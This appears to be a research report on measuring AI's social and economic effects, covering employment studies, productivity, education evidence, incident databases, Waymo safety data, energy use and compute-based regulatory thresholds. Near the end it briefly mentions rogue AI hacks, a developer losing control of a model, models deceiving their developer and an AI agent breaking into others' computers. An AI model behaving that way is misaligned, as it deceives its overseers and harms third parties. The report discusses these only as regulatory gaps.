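The Budget Lab at Yale tracks how the mix of occupations changes across the American workforce. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the most vulnerable occupations' share of employment should shrink. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports on this analysis and describes the labour market as broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release. An update on October 14, 2026 still found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

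This is good evidence against mass displacement, but it hardly contradicts the Stanford result. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the ADP data in November 2022, and about 57% of them were in the more exposed occupations. A gap of 21 points among those exposed workers amounts to roughly 0.9% of all jobs in the sample (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21), which a measure of the whole workforce could easily miss.

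In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland found that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young, because people are taking longer to find new jobs, while the rate of job loss has not increased. The Dallas Fed attributes the fall in young workers' employment mainly to fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the workforce. Students who go straight from university to a job are never counted as unemployed, so the two banks may be describing different parts of the same slowdown in hiring.

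Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) found in *Aggregate or Structural* that workers less exposed to AI account for about half of the overall decline in job-finding since mid-2023. They consider AI exposure an important factor but not the dominant one.

Unemployment among new graduates has been surprisingly ordinary so far, given that they should be the group AI hurts most. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to study the summer of 2026. They found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment relative to earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase over previous years.

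Fairlie and Wu's result weakens the claim that AI is keeping graduates out of work altogether. It is less informative about which jobs graduates get, because one who planned to be a programmer and now works in a café counts as employed. The survey also includes fairly few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest effect. Fairlie and Wu did find some sign that unemployment was higher in occupations that allow remote work, which is one of the main rival explanations.

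The newest Stanford data are another reason for caution. The October update to the public dashboards that the lab launched in June 2026 shows that employment of young women fell over the past year by 5.4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 3.6% in the least exposed fifth. AI can do little of the work in the least exposed jobs, so something else must be hurting young women's employment too. The contrast was clearer for young men, whose employment fell by 3.1% in the most exposed jobs and rose by 1.1% in the least exposed.

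Older workers may be affected too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and over are affected most, with job searches lasting about five weeks longer. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the payroll studies, because Goldman Sachs looked at people who had lost a job, while the payroll studies count everyone who has one. A firm can keep most of its experienced staff while the few it lets go struggle to find new work.

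### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

A much simpler approach is to count the layoffs that companies attribute to AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers normally lay off well over a million people a month.

The count relies on what companies say, and a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Investors usually prefer to hear that a firm is becoming more efficient than that its customers are leaving. A company might also cut staff to pay for AI rather than because AI can do their work. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks layoff announcements, has argued that companies are spending the money for these roles on AI, whether or not AI is replacing the workers.

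The layoff count can also be far too low. It leaves out layoffs at companies that prefer not to mention AI, and it misses hiring freezes, vacancies that are never advertised and teams that shrink as people retire. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. If so, the count misses most of the effect on jobs. In June, Goldman used a model to estimate that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries, roughly twice the monthly average from its layoff count.

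The monthly figures are too erratic to serve as an indicator of what AI can replace. Challenger's firm recorded 38,579 AI-related job cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but only 1,265 in October. AI's effect on employment is very unlikely to have shrunk by 97% in five months. A few large announcements can dominate a month's total, and the reasons that are fashionable for employers to give can change.

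*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses the state's unemployment insurance claims instead of employers' announcements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe its results as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed workers with degrees. Claims are harder to distort than press releases, but they also miss slowdowns in hiring, since a graduate who has never had a job usually can't file one.

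Goldman also estimates that construction work linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. Subtracting the 208,000 from this would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because the 208,000 is a count of announcements and the 319,000 is a model's estimate. The construction jobs will also end when the data centres are finished, and people laid off from work such as graphic design are unlikely to get them.

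### From hours saved to output

AI could make workers more productive without changing how many people are employed. The easiest way to investigate productivity gains is to ask workers how much time AI saves them. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, 637 American and British scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated average time savings in Denmark at only 3%, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week.

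The scientists had newer models, and their work may suit AI better. But both figures depend on people's memory and their guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI. The programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, so these answers need checking against measured results.

Comparing AI users with non-users doesn't show whether AI caused the differences between them. The software company ActivTrak found that people who use AI at work put in 90 minutes more a day than those who don't (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). AI may create extra work, but busy people may also be more likely to try it.

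Even an accurate figure for hours saved doesn't show how much more a worker produces. Suppose a scientist used to need 40 hours for a week's work and now needs 33. If the scientist is equally productive in the other seven hours, output rises by 7/33, or 21%. If only half of that time is productive, output rises by about 11%, and if the scientist spends it waiting for a laboratory, output doesn't rise. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, AI had made it quicker to come up with ideas, but the ideas still needed testing. 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

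### Official productivity statistics

Labour productivity is the value of what an economy produces, adjusted for inflation, divided by the hours people work. A rough calculation shows why AI's effect on it can be hard to see. In the survey of American workers described earlier, about 41% used generative AI for work in late 2025, three years after ChatGPT came out. If each saved 3% of their time and used that time productively, total output would be about 1.2% higher, or 0.4% a year. Quarterly productivity growth routinely moves by more than that for unrelated reasons. If each had instead become 21% more productive, output would have risen by nearly 3% a year from this alone, which would be very easy to see.

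A rise in productivity wouldn't prove that AI was making people better at their jobs. If firms hire fewer beginners, the average worker becomes more experienced and output per hour goes up, even if nobody works faster. Productivity also rises when workers get more equipment, and American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP. Economists try to remove the effect of equipment by calculating total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain.

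That calculation works poorly for intangible investments such as training, new procedures and reorganised teams. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year, and then five of them spend a year working out how to use AI. Output falls to 95 units for the same hours, so measured productivity drops by 5%. The procedures they develop are valuable, but the statistics don't count them as output. If those procedures later raise output to 110 units, the measured rise from 95 overstates the improvement because it leaves out the earlier investment. Economists call this dip and later rise the productivity J-curve.

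The J-curve offers one explanation for Robert Solow's 1987 complaint that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the idea, believes the United States is now moving from the investment phase of AI into a "harvest phase" in which the benefits become measurable. Lichtenberg thinks that, in the current data, AI looks more like a boom in capital spending than a productivity revolution.

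The Danish survey partly fits Brynjolfsson's account. About 26% of the new AI-related tasks involved integrating chatbots into the workplace, which is the sort of investment that might raise productivity later. But another 35% involved checking the quality of AI's work or dealing with ethics and compliance. Some of that work may be permanent, in which case firms will never keep all of the time that AI saves.

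Disappointing productivity figures fit the J-curve explanation just as well as they fit the view that AI isn't very useful. A better test would be whether firms that invested early in training and reorganisation later pull ahead of similar firms that didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't run this test because their records of firms' revenue stopped in 2022.

### The value of free services

Productivity statistics also leave out most of the benefit people get from free chatbots. GDP generally values things at their market price, so a free answer adds almost nothing to GDP and can even reduce it. If someone used to pay $200 for help with a tax form and now gets equally good help from a free chatbot, they are $200 better off, but recorded spending on tax advice falls by $200. The omission could be large, since about 73% of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025 were unrelated to work.

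Economists can estimate the missing value by asking how much people would have to be paid to give up a service for a month. If 100 million people would want an average of $30 each, the service is worth $36 billion a year to them, whatever they pay for it. Hypothetical answers tend to be unreliable, so the better studies make real offers and pay some participants to go without the service.

People's answers depend heavily on what the offer asks them to give up. Someone might accept $5 to give up ChatGPT because they could switch to Claude, but want $50 to give up every chatbot. Adding up separate estimates for each product would therefore undervalue chatbots as a whole. The answers also reflect what people can afford, since $30 means much more to a student than to a surgeon. And they cover only the benefits to the user. A student who gets a free essay from a chatbot may value the chatbot highly,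 but neither that valuation nor any price includes the extra work for the teacher who has to figure out who wrote the essay.

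## Choosing indicators for social harms and benefits

Researchers who want to know whether AI helps children learn, makes roads safer or uses too much electricity often have to build their own indicators, whereas economists who study jobs and output can start from official statistics.

Suppose a school district wants to know whether a homework chatbot is good for its students. It has to make several choices before it collects any data:

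| Choice | Some options for the homework chatbot |
|---|---|
| Whose outcome | All students, the weakest students, teachers |
| Unit | Test points, hours of study, number of students who fail |
| Denominator | Every student enrolled, or every student who uses the chatbot |
| Comparison | No help, a textbook, a human tutor |
| Delay | The same evening, the end of term, ten years later |
| Who decides | The company, the district, researchers, families |

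Any of these can change the answer. If 20 students out of 100 use the chatbot and gain 10 points each, the gain is 10 points per user but only 2 points per student. The average can also rise by 2 points while the students who most need help fall behind, for instance if 80 strong students gain 5 points each and 20 weak ones lose 10. (Adding the results into a composite index would require weights as well.)

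The first people to choose an indicator often end up choosing it for everyone else. Branford and Kraft give the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used benchmark for hateful and toxic language. It scores text with a tool called Perspective API, which is about to shut down. Developers who use the benchmark therefore adopt the tool's criteria for toxicity, including its biases.

### Predicting effects that take years

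At the Stanford workshop, Susan Athey asked for short-term measures that predict long-term outcomes. A school that judges a chatbot by next month's test scores, for example, needs those scores to predict the long-term outcome. Mishra and colleagues record that Athey also warned that improving a short-term measure can work directly against the long-term goal.

Athey and colleagues developed a method called the surrogate index, which combines several short-term measures into one prediction. Researchers first take historical records that include both the short-term measures and the long-term outcome, and fit a model that predicts one from the other. They then run an experiment, apply the model to each participant's short-term results, and compare the averages:

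$$\text{predicted effect} = \bar{h}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{h}_{\text{control}}, \qquad h = E[Y \mid S, X]$$

Here $Y$ is the long-term outcome, $S$ is the set of short-term measures, $X$ is the person's background, and $h$ is the average long-term outcome of people observed in the past with the same $S$ and $X$.

Suppose that in past records each extra test point is associated with a chance of finishing school that is 0.4 percentage points higher, and each extra day of attendance a month with a chance that is 1.5 percentage points higher. If a chatbot raises scores by 5 points but reduces attendance by half a day a month, the predicted chance of finishing school rises by 0.4 × 5 − 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 percentage points.

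*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. The two groups in the experiment must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The link between short-term and long-term results must be the same in the experiment as in the old records. The main assumption is surrogacy, which requires AI to affect the long-term outcome only through the short-term results that researchers measure. Once they know those results and the person's background, knowing whether the person had AI must not help them predict the long-term outcome.

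A homework chatbot could easily break this assumption. If it raises marks by writing students' essays, they will get the same marks as past students who learned to write, but won't have learned to write themselves. Hidden causes are another problem. Motivation may both improve students' marks and make them more likely to finish school, in which case raising marks some other way won't help as much as the old records suggest. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes an extreme case called the surrogate paradox, in which a change to an online service increases short-term engagement but makes people less likely to stay.

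The method can work well under the right conditions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) tested it on 200 experiments at Netflix, using 14 days of data to predict effects at 63 days. The statistical conclusions matched those from direct measurement about 95% of the time, but most experiments of this kind find no clear effect, which makes high agreement easier to reach. The index missed between a fifth and a third of the changes that direct measurement would have approved. The paper still favours the shorter tests because they let the company try more ideas.

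Netflix had plenty of past data and needed to look only seven weeks ahead. Many companies settle for a simpler method. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes the "autosurrogate", which is the short-term effect on a measure, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. A school has a much harder problem because nobody has ten-year records of students who grew up with chatbots, and the old link between good homework and later success may not hold for them.

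### What the education studies can show

Both the delay and the comparison are problems in research on AI in schools. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed this research in November for the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026). Of the 1,686 papers in their collection, 52 (3%) gave strong evidence about cause and effect.

Researchers attempted this in more than 52 papers. Of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 were randomised trials or similar designs. A language model picked out 97 of these for people to read, and 32 met the reviewers' standard. The model may have rejected some good studies, and the collection consists mostly of preprints from one website. Even if all 201 had met the standard, more than three quarters of the new papers would still have been unable to show whether AI caused anything.

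Students generally did better when they used AI to understand material than when they used it to produce work, though neither use helped consistently. In one American study, college students who mainly used AI to draft essays wrote better essays while they had it, but the advantage disappeared when they later wrote one without it. A teacher who looked only at the essays written with AI would have misjudged what the students had learned.

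Another study compared two kinds of practice problems on an online mathematics platform. Some were plain text, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, and others relied on graphs, which were harder to paste. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. They also did relatively worse on text problems in supervised tests. A general decline in effort doesn't easily explain this pattern, because it would have affected both kinds.

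Some of the American studies found that gains from AI lasted between three days and a week. Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet on whether AI produces long-term gains. Most of the new studies took place in universities, so they are weak evidence about ten-year-olds.

*39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on 39 papers that each combine the results of many earlier studies of AI in education. All 39 found substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor, audited 14 of them and found serious flaws, including impossible statistics and references to papers that don't exist. Some of the underlying studies also made very unfair comparisons. In one, nursing students who spent three hours a week studying with an instructor and AI did better than students who had no study sessions, a result that would probably have been much the same without the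 AI.

Publication bias may have made things worse, and combining hundreds of studies can't remove a bias that most of them share. O'Neill found that two thirds of journals' calls for papers on AI in education specifically asked for research on its benefits.

### How AI incidents get counted

The most popular indicator of harm is a count of incidents. The AI Incident Database collects cases in which AI systems in real use caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, and editors also search the news. The editors group reports of the same event under one entry, so fifty articles about one crash count as one incident. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify existing entries by type of risk and severity, because there are too many for people to review.

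The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is more automated from the start. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it gets its data from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor then picks out the events involving AI incidents or hazards. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) uses "incident" only for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm.

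The AI Incident Database had numbered its incidents up to 1,618 by the end of July 2026. In mid-September, the OECD monitor listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards, nearly 11 times as many. Much of the difference must come from their rules for what to include. One of the monitor's September entries is a warning by China's minister of state security about AI and national security, which concerns a possible danger rather than actual harm.

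The number of recorded incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 109 new entries in the AI Incident Database from February to April, when Atherton ran concentrated searches of news from the Balkans and the rest of south-eastern Europe. The next roundup (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 for May to July, including a cluster from Kosovo. That is a 36% increase from one three-month period to the next, but many of the events were old, and some entries came from working through earlier reporting. According to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, the totals for past years also keep changing. Stanford HAI's figure of 362 incidents for 2025 may therefore change in a later edition.

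The number of recorded incidents equals the number of harms multiplied by the share that someone reports and the database includes.

| Harms | Share recorded | Incidents in the database |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 100 |

If the recorded share rises from 5% to 10%, the count doubles even though nobody is worse off. Someone who sees only the database can't tell the second and third rows apart. Laws that require companies to report incidents would also push the count up, at least at first.

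Researchers can sometimes estimate how many harms are missing from incident databases by comparing two of them. Suppose one database has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 20 appear in both. The second database contains 20% of the first one's incidents. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, the total is about 80/0.2, or 400. But this works only if the two databases are independent. Databases that both rely on newspapers will include the same famous cases and omit the same obscure ones, which makes the estimate too low.

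It is hard to find a good denominator for incident counts. The OECD monitor shows incidents as a share of all AI news, and this share has fallen even though incidents seem to be getting more media attention. The share would fall if AI became safer, but also if newspapers published more AI stories on other topics, such as chip companies' profits. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the data more cautiously. It sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks how each theme's share of the coverage changes. This is useful for studying media attention, but a drop in a theme's share does not mean the problem is going away.

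Incident databases are much better at showing what can go wrong than how often it does. An engineer can learn a lot from reading about similar failures in other companies' products without knowing how many there have been.

### Waymo's crash rate

Driverless cars are one of the few areas of AI with decent data for calculating rates of harm, because someone records the miles driven. In September, Waymo (2026) published results covering more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It found 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

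Waymo gives these rates of crashes in which anyone was reported injured:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All locations | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |

The human rate varies far more between cities than Waymo's does. If Waymo moved some of its cars from Phoenix to San Francisco, its overall figure would improve even if every car drove as before.

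To calculate the human rate, Waymo started with police crash records and estimates of total miles driven in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It gave more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It then raised the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. A sceptic might question this last step first. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

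An indicator's unit also matters. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A Waymo that travels 100 miles and hits somebody else's car also has one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing that figure with the human drivers' rate of crashes would make Waymo look twice as dangerous as the human drivers. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both itself and human drivers, which makes the comparison fair.

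Waymo sells the rides and did this analysis itself, so an independent study is useful. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American car insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes compared with human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The reduction was 68% for all crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. In San Francisco it was only 35%, and in Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the Austin sample was small.

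The IIHS researchers also had to make many choices. Driverless car companies were reporting incidents as minor as scraping the underside of a car while entering a parking lot. The researchers removed duplicates and events that weren't really crashes, which left 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of these. They also depended on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

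Waymo (2025) stopped showing comparisons of police-reported crashes on its main safety page, though readers can still download the figures. It explained that California's police data miss many crashes that damage only property, which makes it hard to compare places. This is a good reason, and injuries matter more than property damage. But the change left only the more serious kinds of crash on the page, and IIHS found a larger advantage for injury crashes than for police-reportable ones.

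Waymo compares its cars with all the human drivers in an area, including drunk and exhausted ones. This is the right comparison for estimating the effect of replacing average driving with Waymo. A sober, attentive person deciding whether to drive or take a Waymo would want a tougher comparison, with other sober, attentive drivers. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for those drivers or for taxi drivers.

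A lower crash rate per mile also does not guarantee fewer injuries in total. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. If some passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home, Waymo prevented fewer crashes than that.

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, after three entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. These incidents don't contradict the 82% figure, because that comparison covers surface streets. They wouldn't have counted as crashes anyway, since Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing collided. A regulator worried about a rare disaster therefore also needs an indicator of near misses.

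Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out that Waymo's software keeps changing. The total combines miles from many versions, so it can hide a recent improvement or fault. The evidence that Waymo's cars have caused fewer injuries per mile on city streets is still strong, because two organisations using different methods found nearly the same reduction.

### Energy per question and energy in total

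Energy has a more obvious unit than safety, but AI's electricity use can look trivial or enormous depending on whether it is reported per prompt or as an annual total. In August 2025, Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025.

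The two figures are compatible. If a billion people each sent ten such prompts a day, they would use about 0.9 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.2% of the data-centre total. It would take about 5.5 trillion prompts a day, nearly 700 for every person on earth, to use all 485 terawatt-hours. Most of the total must therefore go to other things, including video, storage, ordinary business software, AI training and AI tasks much heavier than a short text question. Because the total includes non-AI uses, it doesn't measure AI's electricity use either.

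Google's figure depends on what the company counted. It includes cooling and the machines that sit idle in case demand rises, but leaves out training, the network and the user's own device. Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours, less than half as much.

Google also chose the median, which is unaffected by how much energy the largest prompts use. Suppose 99 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and one long agent task uses 100. The median is still 0.24, but the average is 1.24, and total consumption is the average multiplied by the number of prompts. The median is a fair figure for someone concerned about the energy used by a single question.

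Total energy use can also rise while the energy per prompt falls. Google reported that the energy for a median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. If people then sent 50 times as many prompts of the same kind, total use would still rise by about half. Energy per prompt is useful to an engineer comparing two chips, but a town deciding whether to approve a data centre needs to know how much power the site will draw at its busiest hour. That can't be worked out from Google's figure or the worldwide total.

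### Frameworks, and what developers publish

Researchers have proposed frameworks to keep evaluators from measuring only what is convenient. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind described three layers of evaluation. The capability layer covers what the system produces in a test, the human interaction layer covers what happens when people use it, and the systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and the environment.

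The harm from false medical advice can be measured at three layers. At the first, a tester counts how often a chatbot gives such advice. At the second, researchers check whether users believe it and act on it. At the third, they might look for changes in vaccination rates or in trust in doctors. The results can differ at each layer. For example, a chatbot that is rarely wrong may do more harm than one that is often wrong if people stop checking its answers and a hundred times as many of them use it. Weidinger and colleagues found that most existing safety evaluations covered only the first layer.

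*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023), by Irene Solaiman and colleagues, lists seven types of impact to evaluate in the technical system: bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance, privacy, financial costs, environmental costs, and the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content. It lists five more to evaluate in society: trust and autonomy, inequality and violence, concentration of authority, labour and creativity, and the wider environment.

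A checklist like this makes omissions visible, such as when a company publishes a bias score but nothing about the people who labelled its data. The checklist is less helpful for deciding how to measure effects such as concentration of authority, because researchers don't agree on a unit and no single company's tests could capture the effect.

Developers publish few of these evaluations. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Anka Reuel, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 183 evaluations published after release. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time in areas such as bias and environmental impact. Academics and nonprofits covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance better.

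Outsiders can test a finished model for stereotypes, but only the developer knows where the training data came from, how much it paid its content moderators and what the model cost. In interviews, developers said such disclosures tended to get low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them. The study measures only what companies disclosed, and some may have done evaluations that they never published.

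### Harms that a number can't settle

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours. This can count as one case in an incident database, or as one error among thousands of correct matches in an accuracy test. Neither count shows much about what the police did wrong or what they owe him.

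The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry made a broader version of this argument in *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016), a study of indicators for human rights and violence against women. To make cases comparable, people who build indicators have to remove local details, and those details often explain why something was a violation. The resulting number looks objective, which makes it harder for the people affected to dispute the choices behind it.

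Adding up harms and benefits causes a further problem when rights are involved. Suppose a face-matching system helps police solve 100 more burglaries a year and leads to two wrongful arrests. An index that gives each solved burglary one point and each wrongful arrest minus 20 would put the system 60 points ahead. But solving more burglaries doesn't weaken Williams's complaint. Similarly, under the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights, a company's good works elsewhere do not offset a failure to respect rights.

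A strong reply is that people are easy to ignore without numbers to show how they are harmed. A police force can dismiss one wrongful arrest as bad luck much more easily than a pattern in which most of the people wrongly arrested are Black. In the health programmes described earlier, researchers had to count to discover that the software was underestimating the needs of Black patients as a group, which no single patient could have known.

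Counting cases helps establish how common a harm is and who suffers it, but it is a poor way to decide whether the harm is acceptable. A city can collect error rates for facial recognition and still forbid arrests based on a match alone, whatever the rates are.

Some communities object to the use of their data without consent. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has refused to give its recordings of the Māori language to large technology companies because it wants Māori to control how others use them. A company that took such recordings anyway might build a speech recogniser with a much lower error rate in Māori. This would benefit some speakers, but it would not resolve the broadcaster's objection.

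## How governments use AI measurements, and what has come of it

In 2021, governments mostly learned about AI by occasionally convening experts. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, argued that this was too slow and proposed that governments hire staff and build tools to measure AI continuously. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic. They thought universities and companies could do some of the work, but wanted governments to set the aims and keep the core data so that industry wouldn't be evaluating itself.

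Most of what they proposed now exists in some form, though often outside government.

| Proposal in 2021 | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test AI systems already in use for harms | Much less than testing before release |
| Track research through papers and benchmarks | Plenty, mostly from universities and nonprofits |
| Assess AI's ability in fields that matter to policy | Government institutes that test for cyber and biological risks |
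| Monitor adoption across the economy | Official business surveys in the United States and Europe |
| Monitor cases of harm nationally | Databases built from news stories, and some new reporting duties |
| Monitor who controls computing power, data and talent | Mostly private estimates, because companies keep the figures secret |

The biggest gap is probably in monitoring AI after its release. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a March 2026 report in which NIST, the American standards agency, found that tests before release had become sophisticated while monitoring after release remained underdeveloped. Experts don't yet have even a shared vocabulary for this monitoring.

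Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments ignored their advice, companies would know more and more that governments didn't, new systems would take policymakers by surprise, and hurried laws would follow. Governments have done part of what the two asked, so this isn't a clean test of the prediction, but companies still know much more than governments do. Whittlestone and Clark's plan would have left much of that gap in place, because they wrote in a footnote that governments would analyse products on the market and wouldn't seek more access than an ordinary customer gets. That is a serious limitation now that companies keep their strongest models in-house.

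### How training compute became a legal trigger

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most powerful models need a way to pick them out. They have mostly chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. For a typical language model, the developer can estimate it from the design:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (adjustable internal connections) the model uses for each token, and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to predict a token and four more to work out how to adjust the model afterwards. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about $6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{13} = 1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

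The other method starts from the hardware:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{share of peak speed achieved} \times \text{time}$$

Suppose a company runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, and each averages 40% of its peak speed of $10^{15}$ operations a second. The total is about $6.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines accept either method, as long as the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer that estimates $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP could therefore be slightly over the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ without knowing it.

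California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher than that one. Both example models would fall between the two.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{26}$ FLOP |
| Role of other criteria | The Commission can designate models below the threshold | Some duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
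| Main duties | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of risks from internal use |

In the EU, a model that crosses the compute threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but its developer can try to persuade the Commission that it doesn't. California's threshold applies more automatically, partly because of changes lawmakers made to the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents by excluding models below the compute threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's definitions by regulation. They also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised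 the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

### The Claude models below California's threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. Some of them had advanced the frontier of AI ability, and some had used far less than that amount, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. McCandlish said that many recent gains came from better algorithms, not just more computing power.

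This is a serious problem for a fixed threshold. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that needs $10^{26}$ FLOP today would need about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ in a year and $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ in two. The last figure is below even the EU's threshold. The estimate is very uncertain, but Anthropic's disclosure shows that California already has this problem.

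Some models may still exceed the $10^{26}$ threshold. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and another commenter guesses that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, were above the threshold. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53, so the company would still need a safety framework. But the duties to publish a report on a new model and to report incidents apply only to models above the threshold.

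McCandlish said that relying on the compute threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 also failed to cover a hack involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. A lower threshold might not fix it. When a developer loses control of a model, for example, SB 53 counts it as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured (models that deceive their own developer are a separate category), and an AI agent could break into another company's computers without hurting anyone.

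Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to $10^{25}$ FLOP. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. Outsiders can't check that belief, since the leading companies usually keep their compute figures secret.

### Is there a better trigger?

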